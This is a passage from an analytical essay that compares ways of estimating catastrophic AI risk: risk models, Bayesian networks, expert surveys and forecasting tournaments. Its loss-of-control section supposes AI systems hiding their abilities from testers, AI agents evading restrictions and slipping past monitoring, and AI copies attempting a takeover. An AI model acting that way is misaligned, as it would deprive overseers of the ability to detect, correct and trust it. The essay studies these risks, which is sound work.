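Their example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. The nodes include how convincing AI makes the messages, how well it selects victims, how much of the work it automates, and how effective the defences are. Different kinds of evidence can inform each node. In one experiment, 54% of people clicked on links in messages from an automated system, about as many as for human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. The number of phishing attacks recorded per quarter also quadrupled between spring 2020 and spring 2025. This is much weaker evidence about AI, because the period begins more than two years before ChatGPT's release and criminals had other reasons to send more messages.

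Evidence about an effect also changes the probability of its causes. Suppose analysts think it 30% likely that AI gives ordinary criminals expert-level help. They expect phishing losses to double with 80% probability if it does, and with 20% probability if it doesn't. Losses then double. The probability of expert-level help rises to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%

and the network passes this change on to every other node that depends on it. Analysts can also run it in reverse, asking which advance in AI would do most to push the risk over the limit.

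Researchers have used Bayesian networks for other dangers with few past cases, including ship collisions and chemical plant accidents that set off further accidents. The networks are hard to fill in, because a node with five causes, each with four possible values, needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations. Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, so they are poor at representing a contest in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. Even a perfect network would not settle how much risk is too much, which Jackson and colleagues call a question for society rather than statistics.

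### Probabilistic risk assessment with broad bands

Wisakanto and colleagues start with the AI system rather than a known type of attack. Their assessors go through its abilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed fixed. They separate the harm the system could cause by doing something dangerous well from the harm it could cause by mistake. Then they trace paths to harm, both forwards from the system and backwards from the disasters they want to avoid.

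Assessors place each scenario in one of six severity bands, from minor to globally catastrophic, and in a likelihood band. A spreadsheet combines the results into a report card. They aim for breadth, on the view that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than a precise answer to the wrong one. Breadth is sensible when the worst danger may be one that nobody has studied, but the bands can hide changes in risk. If each band covers a factor of ten, the threefold increase in the invented example could fall inside a single band and not show in the results. When team members disagree, they also lean towards the highest reasonable estimate, so the report card is more cautious than an average of their views would be.

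| | Six-step method (Murray and colleagues) | Bayesian network for thresholds (Jackson and colleagues) | Probabilistic risk assessment for AI (Wisakanto and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it represents | Particular attacks, step by step | Causes that together push risk over a limit | Many paths from an AI system to harm in society |
| Result | Range of yearly damage | Probability of crossing the limit | Bands of severity and likelihood |
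| What it needs | Past rates, benchmarks and many expert estimates | Probabilities for every combination of causes, with regular updates | Assessors with broad knowledge and written reasons |
| What it leaves out | Most scenarios, many correlations and extreme losses | Feedback loops and the choice of limit | Fine differences and exact totals |

The methods work fairly well together. A broad assessment can find the scenarios worth modeling in detail, and a network can connect scenarios that share a cause. Murray and colleagues already calculate their totals with a simple Bayesian network that contains parts of fault and event trees.

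### Checking a model against events

Flood modellers can backtest their work by giving a model only the information available at some past date and comparing its predictions with what happened next. This is difficult for AI-assisted cybercrime, because records of the damage disagree and AI ability changes alongside other factors. For catastrophes it is nearly impossible. If one model gives a 2% yearly chance of disaster and another gives 0.2%, the probability of ten years without a disaster is 82% under the first and 98% under the second. A disaster-free decade would therefore barely favour the second model, even though the two estimates differ tenfold.

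In a smaller check, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of 12 probabilities and asked a cybersecurity expert to review all 12. The expert disputed all three changed values. This is mildly encouraging, but the expert knew that some values might be false, and the only comment on a figure raised from 70% to 90% was that the estimates felt a little high. The exercise suggests that a reviewer can notice large errors, but not that the original figures were right. According to the notes accompanying those figures, the source material was weak.

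Predictions made in advance would be a better test. One of the group's risk models predicts that one class of criminals will carry out many more attacks that both steal and lock data once AI models master a benchmark called BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to detect. They also want to publish predictions before uplift studies, because these studies can test a single step in a causal chain even when the whole chain can't be tested.

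Modellers can also test a model for internal faults. In sensitivity analysis, they change one number at a time to see how far the answer moves, which shows where an error would affect the result most. They can also compare the model's structure with known attacks. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether a network, given earlier data, would have anticipated events such as a 2025 spying campaign in which, according to Anthropic, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. A written list of assumptions also helps modellers revise the affected numbers when a much stronger AI model or a new kind of attack appears, without waiting for an annual review.

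Participants in the workshop on AI risk modelling also favoured building several different models of the same risk, as climate scientists do. Two models may give different estimates of total damage but point to the same defence as the most helpful, and that may be enough to make a decision. Such a match is weaker evidence if both models rely on the same experts or benchmark.

### From present misuse to loss of control

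Murray and colleagues have tested their method in depth only on cyberattacks, but they believe it also applies to loss of control. They argue that loss-of-control scenarios also have an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. This is true, and Carlsmith's argument and the ASI-PATH fault tree already have this form, but it is hard to find numbers for the steps.

They mention in passing that loss of control has no baseline without AI, but this is a bigger obstacle than they suggest. In the invented example, records could support the $20 million baseline, and experts would have to judge only how much AI changes it. Without AI, the risk of losing control to AI is zero, so the whole estimate rests on judgement, with no history to constrain it.

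Counting attempts is no easier, because a million copies of one AI model share the same training, while twenty criminal groups make roughly separate decisions. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of trying to seize power. If the copies are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one tries. If the risk comes instead from a one-in-a-million chance that training went wrong in a way that affects every copy, there is a one-in-a-million chance that they all try, and otherwise none do. A single copy is equally likely to try in both cases, so testing one copy cannot distinguish between them.

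The link from test scores to risk also breaks down once AI surpasses human ability, because it relies on tasks that the best models still fail, and these run out. A system that wanted to take control might have a strong reason to hide its ability from testers, whereas a criminal's AI tool may have none. The shared cause that Murray and colleagues expect to dominate their models would then be part of the danger.

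Choosing scenarios from history works badly too, since no AI takeover has ever happened. Cybersecurity modellers can consult MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that real attackers use, but according to the workshop report, nothing equivalent exists for loss of control. A system much smarter than the modellers could also pick a route they had left out, so a low total would provide very little reassurance.

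The method is more promising for AI agents that companies use now. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a year, try to evade their restrictions in one task in 100,000, and escape the monitoring in 5% of those attempts. The company should expect five undetected cases a year. It can measure the number of tasks, test the monitoring with staged attempts, and see whether better monitoring or better training would help more.

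But the figure of five cases doesn't necessarily apply to a more capable system. If the agents became ten times as likely to try and also escaped notice half the time, the number would rise to 500. The same improvement in ability could cause both changes.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and finds that all five manage their worst dangers by combining probabilities with deterministic guarantees, which rule out certain unacceptable events under stated conditions. AI developers can't yet offer strong guarantees of this kind, because nobody designs a neural network part by part. The paper therefore calls for research into provably safe AI systems. Without a proof of safety, a regulator who set a limit of one in a million for loss of control would currently have no credible calculation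 to compare with it.

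## Asking experts

When a risk model has no data for a step, its builders ask experts for an estimate. Many researchers skip the model and ask experts directly how likely a catastrophe is. Anyone who does this has to decide whom to ask, how to word the question, whether to let respondents learn from one another, and how to report the answers.

Four recent surveys made these choices very differently. Three were mentioned earlier: the AI Impacts survey, the Delphi study led from MIT, and LEAP. The fourth is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), in which a team at University College London asked researchers to name, in their own words, the one thing about AI that most worried them.

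| | Grace and colleagues (AI Impacts) | O’Donovan and colleagues | Saeri and colleagues (Delphi study) | Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP, ninth wave) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of answers | October 2023 | June and July 2024 | Late 2025 | May and June 2026 |
| Respondents | 2,778 authors from six leading AI venues | 4,260 authors of AI preprints | 272 experts | A standing panel of AI experts, plus superforecasters and the public |
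| Response rate | 15% | 4% | Recruited panel | Recruited panel |
| Task | Give probabilities, once | Name one worry | Rate 24 risks over three rounds | Give probabilities and reasons, in repeated surveys |
| Main result on catastrophe | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on wording, for extinction or severe disempowerment | 3% named existential risk | 18 of 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years | By 2030, 2050 and 2100: 0.08%, 1% and 2% if AI progress is slow; 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid |

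### Whom to ask

Experts on AI are not necessarily experts on catastrophe. Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Only about 10% of those who replied said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace and colleagues also warn that their respondents may not be skilled at forecasting in general. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 randomly selected authors from a preprint site, including scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool.

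The Forecasting Research Institute also puts LEAP's questions to superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. Some of them qualified through their results in an online geopolitical tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Experts put the chance of a major AI harm event by 2050 at 62%, superforecasters at 70% and the general public at 35%. If AI experts were simply exaggerating the importance of their own subject, we would expect a lower figure from the superforecasters.

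Most people who receive a survey don't answer it, and those who do may differ from the rest. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started their survey. Only 5.3% finished, and the team analysed answers from 4.3% of those invited. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, uses the 4.3% figure when comparing that survey with her own, in which 15% took part.

The AI Impacts survey had a 15% response rate, which leaves room for a large error. Half of the respondents, or 7.5% of the people contacted, gave extinction or something similarly bad at least a 5% chance. If we knew nothing about the other 85%, the true share of contacted researchers with this view could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%.

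Grace gives several reasons to think that the respondents were fairly typical. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the team paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so it is very unlikely that worried activists produced the result.

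The opposite problem is that some sceptics refused to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that such refusals might account for about 10% of non-respondents. If all of those people would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the share of researchers giving at least 5% would fall only from 50% to about 46%.

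Other gaps are harder to measure. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspects junior people are more likely to reply. Women were about a third less likely to respond than average, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People with first degrees from Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction, so correcting for this would raise the estimate.

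Selection affects the results much more when organisers bring together people who already share a concern. This probably helps explain the median answer of 25% among the 59 attendees of the 2026 summit on existential risk. The mean was 34%, and the lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median for the main AI Impacts question. People who consider the risk negligible rarely make a career of reducing it, and the organisers had little reason to invite them.

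The attendees may still be right, and they have probably spent far more time on the arguments than most AI researchers. But we can't tell from their answers whether they became worried by studying the subject or studied it because they were already worried. The 25% is a good summary of what this community believes, but only weak evidence about the size of the risk.

### How to word the question

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, because they think it treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. Their own open question drew 3,718 answers, which they sorted by hand into 51 categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse with 9.9%, misinformation with 8.8% and the effect on jobs with 7.1%. Existential risk received 3.4%, which they present as a corrective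 to AI safety's emphasis on long-term, speculative dangers.

The result is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears. A researcher who gave extinction a 10% chance but considered a flood of misinformation certain could reasonably have named misinformation. The count also depends on how the answers were categorized. "Alignment and control" was separate from existential risk and made up 4.0% of the answers, and "disempowerment" made up another 1.0%, so up to 8.4% of the answers concerned dangers that many other researchers would group together. The team says in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the answers are valuable for what they reveal about researchers' perceptions, not as predictions.

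Asking experts for probabilities can reveal mixed views that a single overall judgment does not. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought that machines able to outdo people at every task were more likely to have good results than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave an extremely good one at least 5%. So although O'Donovan and colleagues find that 87% of researchers think AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, some of those researchers may still consider a catastrophe too likely to ignore.

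Critics of the AI Impacts survey have more specific complaints about its wording. Dietterich points out that some questions told respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines better than humans at everything. The answers are conditional forecasts, which mislead only if someone quotes them without the condition. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part because the questions did not explain how AI would cause extinction. His complaint is harder to answer, since people who imagine different machines and disasters are in effect answering different questions. But a question that named one mechanism would leave out the others.

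Some critics also suspect that money influenced the wording of the survey questions. AI Impacts has received funds from backers of effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on existential risk from AI. Grace replies that money for this kind of survey is easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. The team published the questions, so readers can judge them for themselves.

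Few surveys cover superintelligence itself. Grace and colleagues came close when they asked how soon AI would be vastly better than humans in all professions after machines could first do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of this happening within two years of that point and a 60% chance within 30 years.

The respondents' forecasts of when machines would first reach that human level varied greatly with the wording. Researchers asked some respondents how many years it would take for the chance to reach certain levels, including 50%, and asked others for the chance after fixed numbers of years. The first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group's put it at 34. Changing "tasks" to "occupations" made an even larger difference. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but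 put the same chance for every occupation at 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so at least one of these dates must be badly wrong.

The most extreme case comes from an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), an online critique of the institute's later work, reports the results. People who stated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Those who stated it as a 1-in-X chance, after seeing examples such as the probability of being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is smaller by a factor of 750,000.

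The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. The examples may have lowered answers as much as the percentage scale raised them. One in 15 million is hardly believable either, because it gives almost no weight to nuclear war or an engineered plague over more than 70 years. Most likely, many people have no definite number in mind and choose one that looks small on the scale they are given, which is often 1% or 5% on a percentage scale.

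Grace describes the same worry about her own survey, where people with little practice in using probabilities may write 5% when they mean 0.01% or less. The finding that people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else counts against the theory that activists took over the survey, but it is also what we would expect if respondents wrote 5% to mean "unlikely". LEAP's experts are less open to this objection, since their medians go down to 0.08%. A simple test would be to ask the same experts in both formats and have anyone whose answers conflict explain which one they believe.

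Readers can also mistake a precisely worded forecast for a broader one. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. The strict wording lets the Forecasting Research Institute score the forecast later, but the 50% does not cover every kind of government restriction.

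### Whether respondents confer

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey spent about 15 minutes on it and did not have to defend their predictions. Dietterich doubts that most of them analyzed the risks carefully. An advantage of working alone is that errors in opposite directions can cancel out, whereas people who have discussed the question may all make the same error.

LEAP requires more effort from its experts. Across its first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each, and together the experts wrote over 460,000 words explaining their forecasts. These explanations help readers interpret the numbers. In the ninth wave, for example, optimists and pessimists about catastrophe agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. The explanations also show that forecasters used the same event, Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos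 model, to support opposite forecasts. Some took it as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to step in soon, while others argued that voluntary restraint by companies makes government action less necessary.

The Delphi study went further and let experts revise their answers over three rounds after seeing one another's reasons. This should remove disagreements caused only by misread definitions, and anonymity reduces the influence of famous experts. But it is hard to tell whether an expert who moves towards the group was persuaded by a good argument or simply dislikes standing out. Researchers could check by asking everyone who changed an answer which argument persuaded them. If most could not name one, the agreement would be weak evidence for the group's answer.

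Discussion cannot fix a question that doesn't suit its rating scale. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems, but the severity scale did not cover harm to AI, so the organisers told experts to adapt the part about human rights. Several experts commented that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing rather than a judgement of how much the risk mattered. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main chart.

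### How to report the result

The Delphi panel gave "dangerous capabilities", such as skill at deception or weapons design, a 21.5% chance of leading to catastrophe by late 2030, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval describes only the uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, so it does not mean that the risk almost certainly lies between those two figures. Asking ten times as many experts would narrow the interval even if none of them knew anything new. Saeri and colleagues likewise describe the figures as summaries of belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

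The 21.5% is also hard to reconcile with LEAP. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050 and, if one happens, a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying these gives roughly

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16%

for an event by 2031. The Delphi panel's catastrophe requires far more deaths than LEAP's event or the same financial loss, and the 21.5% covers only one of 24 risks. On those two measures it should be less likely, not more.

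The gap may exist partly because the Delphi scale also counts intangible harms such as the collapse of democracy, and the two panels may also disagree. It could also come from the choice of average, because Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can raise, while LEAP reports medians. Saeri and colleagues' data are public, so anyone can check how much of the gap the choice of average explains.

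In November 2025, LEAP's launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), misreported a forecast by stating that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had instead predicted what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose the rapid scenario as "best matching the general level of AI progress". The online critique compares this to an election, where a forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

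The two numbers can differ greatly. Let *p* be an expert's probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of panellists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and *b* the share who would choose it even if it did not. Then

expected share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

An expert who thinks the panel will use the label freely might set *a* at 90% and *b* at 20%. An answer of 23% implies that *p* is about 4%. Another expert, who thinks panellists will be reluctant to use it, might set *a* at 50% and *b* at 5%, and the same answer implies that *p* is 40%. Some experts may also have misread the question and given their own probability, so nobody can calculate *p* from the 23%.

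One of the LEAP report's writers defended the format, saying it lets the institute reward accurate forecasts. People may still argue in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but the institute can count the panel's votes. That aim is sensible, though the institute could also have asked for the plain probability. By early December 2025, it had corrected the wording in both the report and the launch post. The correction still matters for the catastrophe forecasts because 23% is not the probability of rapid progress, so it is the wrong weight to use when averaging the slow and rapid figures.

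*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress, which might lead experts to expect more. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The LEAP writer replied that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true. The objection is now weaker for software, since METR's estimate of the longest time horizon had passed eight hours by March 2026. But the scenarios may still have influenced the answers, and only a second version of the question with a lower starting point could show how much.

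A survey report should also state when people answered. The AI Impacts figures are now three years old. In just one year, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Grace ran another round in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but they don't seem to have appeared yet.

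Even a few weeks' difference in timing can affect a survey's results. *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), reports answers collected from people working in US national security between 30 April and 15 July 2026. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the report's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, says that the recent cybersecurity incidents in which companies lost control of leading models all happened after the survey closed, and that she is sure they would have influenced the results.

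News stories often leave out the details that readers need to judge a survey. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Readers would need the original survey to tell how many people the organisers invited, how many answered and what alternatives they could choose. The result also shows a policy preference, not an estimate of risk. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% might want to slow down because so much is at stake, while another who puts it at 20% might oppose a slowdown for fear that less careful developers would take the lead.

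### Estimates from individuals

Public statements by individuals are the least structured kind of expert judgement. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives, in a post that drew more than 110 million views. The table lists estimates reported in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* and Chivers' (2026) *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Some of these estimates are older than the controversy.

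| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, head of Alignment Science at Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction | Within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, research scientist at DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and AI pioneer | 10–20% | Human extinction | None |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | AI catastrophe | None |
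| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board member | "Meaningful risk" | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | "The very near term" |

The estimates cover different outcomes and most have no date, although the numbers look close together. Amodei's 25% could include disasters that most people survive. Christiano gave no number in that warning, and a reader could take "meaningful" to mean 2% or 30%. Axios adds that people inside an AI company may use a 10% chance of doom as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while the public hears it as a measured failure rate, like an aeroplane's.

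Hubinger's estimate is specific enough to compare with LEAP's survey of experts. The panel's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe, meaning the death of a tenth of humanity, was 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. This implies a little under 1% by 2036 if the yearly risk is constant between those dates, or about 2% assuming rapid AI progress. Hubinger's figure is for extinction, a much worse outcome, yet it is at least five times the panel's median even assuming rapid progress.

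Agreement among these well-known people is weak evidence that they are right and the panel is wrong. They work in overlapping circles and know one another's arguments, so their estimates are not independent. News coverage also favors alarming estimates, because a researcher who puts the risk at 0.1% has no reason to resign over it and is less newsworthy. But people inside the companies may know things that a panel does not. Besides giving the 10% estimate, Hubinger said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. That statement deserves more weight than the estimate, because others can question the company about it and check it against what the company does.

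## Testing whether forecasters deserve trust

Experts disagree widely about AI, and one way to choose between them is to check how well each has predicted other things. Weather forecasters build a track record in weeks and election forecasters in years. Nobody can build one by forecasting extinction, so researchers have tried to judge forecasters by their answers to easier questions or by how well they predict one another's forecasts.

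### How to score a forecast

The Brier score measures the gap between a probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For *n* forecasts,

Brier score = ((*p*₁ − *o*₁)² + … + (*p*ₙ − *o*ₙ)²) / *n*

Lower scores are better. In this invented example, two people forecast the same three events.

| Event | Outcome | Ana's forecast | Ana's penalty | Ben's forecast | Ben's penalty |
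|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank cuts interest rates | Happened | 80% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Government falls | Did not happen | 30% | 0.09 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Two countries sign a treaty | Did not happen | 10% | 0.01 | 20% | 0.04 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.047** | | **0.15** |

Someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25.

The Brier score rewards honesty as well as knowledge. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for reporting 70%, and 0.25 for exaggerating to 90%. The logarithmic score also rewards honesty but penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily, with an infinite penalty for giving 0% to an event that then happens.

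Neither score works for forecasts of extinction. Suppose a forecaster believes humanity has a 10% chance of dying out by 2100. If it does, nobody will be left to award the score. If it survives, a forecast of 10% receives a Brier penalty of 0.01 and a forecast of 0% receives none. A forecaster who cared only about the score would therefore say 0% whatever they believed. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares this to asking an adviser how likely a firm is to go bankrupt, when the firm will pay the adviser only if it survives.

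Even for rare events that leave survivors, it takes many scored forecasts to detect exaggeration. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher, an evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare dangers.

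That claim is too strong, because an evaluator can examine just the events to which a forecaster gave 1%. If there are 300 such events, independent of one another, and none of them happens, the forecaster's 1% is probably too high, because a correct 1% would produce that result only about 5% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor also raise a harder problem, which is whether such a record is evidence of how well someone can forecast AI. If someone with an excellent record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, that record would give us no reason to believe it.

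### Rewarding people for predicting one another

If a forecast can't be checked against events, an organiser can compare it with other people's forecasts. The simplest scheme pays people for giving the same answer. In Lehmann's example, two players label a picture of a lynx. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should still write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the difference. An expert with unusual knowledge about AI would likewise lose money by using it.

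Reciprocal scoring tries to reduce this problem by scoring forecasters in groups. The organiser assigns forecasters to groups at random and rewards each group for how close its median forecast is to another group's. If careful work brings everyone nearer to the truth, and nobody has a better way to guess the other group's answer, the best strategy is to work hard and answer honestly.

Ezra Karger and colleagues tested the idea in 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who each did ten forecasting tasks. One group received no reward for accuracy, a second received an ordinary score, and a third earned more for predicting what a team of superforecasters had said. The third group was significantly more accurate than the first and about as accurate as the second. But Lehmann points out that these people were predicting the forecasts of a team they had good reason to think was better informed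 than they were. Experts of equal standing might behave differently or collude.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and found the evidence for them sparse and weak, mainly because most are too complicated for participants to follow. The best-tested technique is to tell people that honest answers will earn them the most, without explaining how. In one experiment, people donating real money gave 44% of their earnings, while those asked a hypothetical question said they would give 77%. With the assurance about honesty, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. This technique is a good way to get people to report what they know about themselves, but honesty doesn't make a guess about extinction accurate.

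### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and others experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related dangers. Over four stages, they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the organisers applied reciprocal scoring to questions about the years after 2030 and gave prizes for good written arguments.

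The table gives median forecasts of extinction and catastrophe from AI, including the experts' 3% and 12% mentioned earlier. Extinction means a population below 5,000, and catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity.

| Group | Extinction by 2030 | Extinction by 2050 | Extinction by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
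| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 12% |
| Best fifth of superforecasters at reciprocal scoring | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% | 1.82% |
| Best fifth of AI experts at reciprocal scoring | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimated probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times theirs for 2030, so the relative gap was larger for the nearer date. Their arguments were not very technical. Teams that gave low estimates wrote that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. Teams that gave high estimates wrote that an AI system might need to succeed only once, or might cool the planet to suit its computers.

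People who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. That would favour the low estimates if skill at reciprocal scoring carried over to forecasting the distant future, but there are reasons for doubt. The best fifth of AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters' advantage over the experts came entirely from predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small social group and have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have known each other's opinions better without knowing more about AI.

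The discussion barely narrowed the gap. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. In comments on the announcement, some participants blame the format, describing hastily written notes, large teams of mostly anonymous usernames, and feedback that arrived more than a week later, when they had forgotten their own reasoning. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

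The two groups also had different backgrounds. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and pandemics, which suggests that part of the disagreement was about how dangerous the world is in general. The institute later paired sceptics with worried experts to investigate why they disagreed.

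### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability they gave to results that AI systems went on to achieve.

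| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Experts were less wrong than superforecasters about AI but more wrong about climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

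Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. Neither rule helps forecast extinction, because there is no trend to extend.

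The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of existential risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This weakens the argument from reciprocal scoring. Hadshar mentions some evidence that people who predict others well also make better short-range forecasts, but in this tournament the better short-range forecasters were no less worried than the rest.

The four results are only weak evidence that the AI experts, who were less surprised by AI progress, should be trusted on AI risk, because anyone who expected slow progress would have missed all four. A forecaster can also be wrong about the speed of progress without being wrong about its danger. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters'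 median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still about six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement between the groups was about what such systems would do.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

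### AI models as forecasters

ForecastBench, which the institute also runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about future events. Some questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report that in October 2025 superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101.

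In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This means that the institute could not rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing that the systems were equally accurate. The superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate how they would have done on newer ones. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

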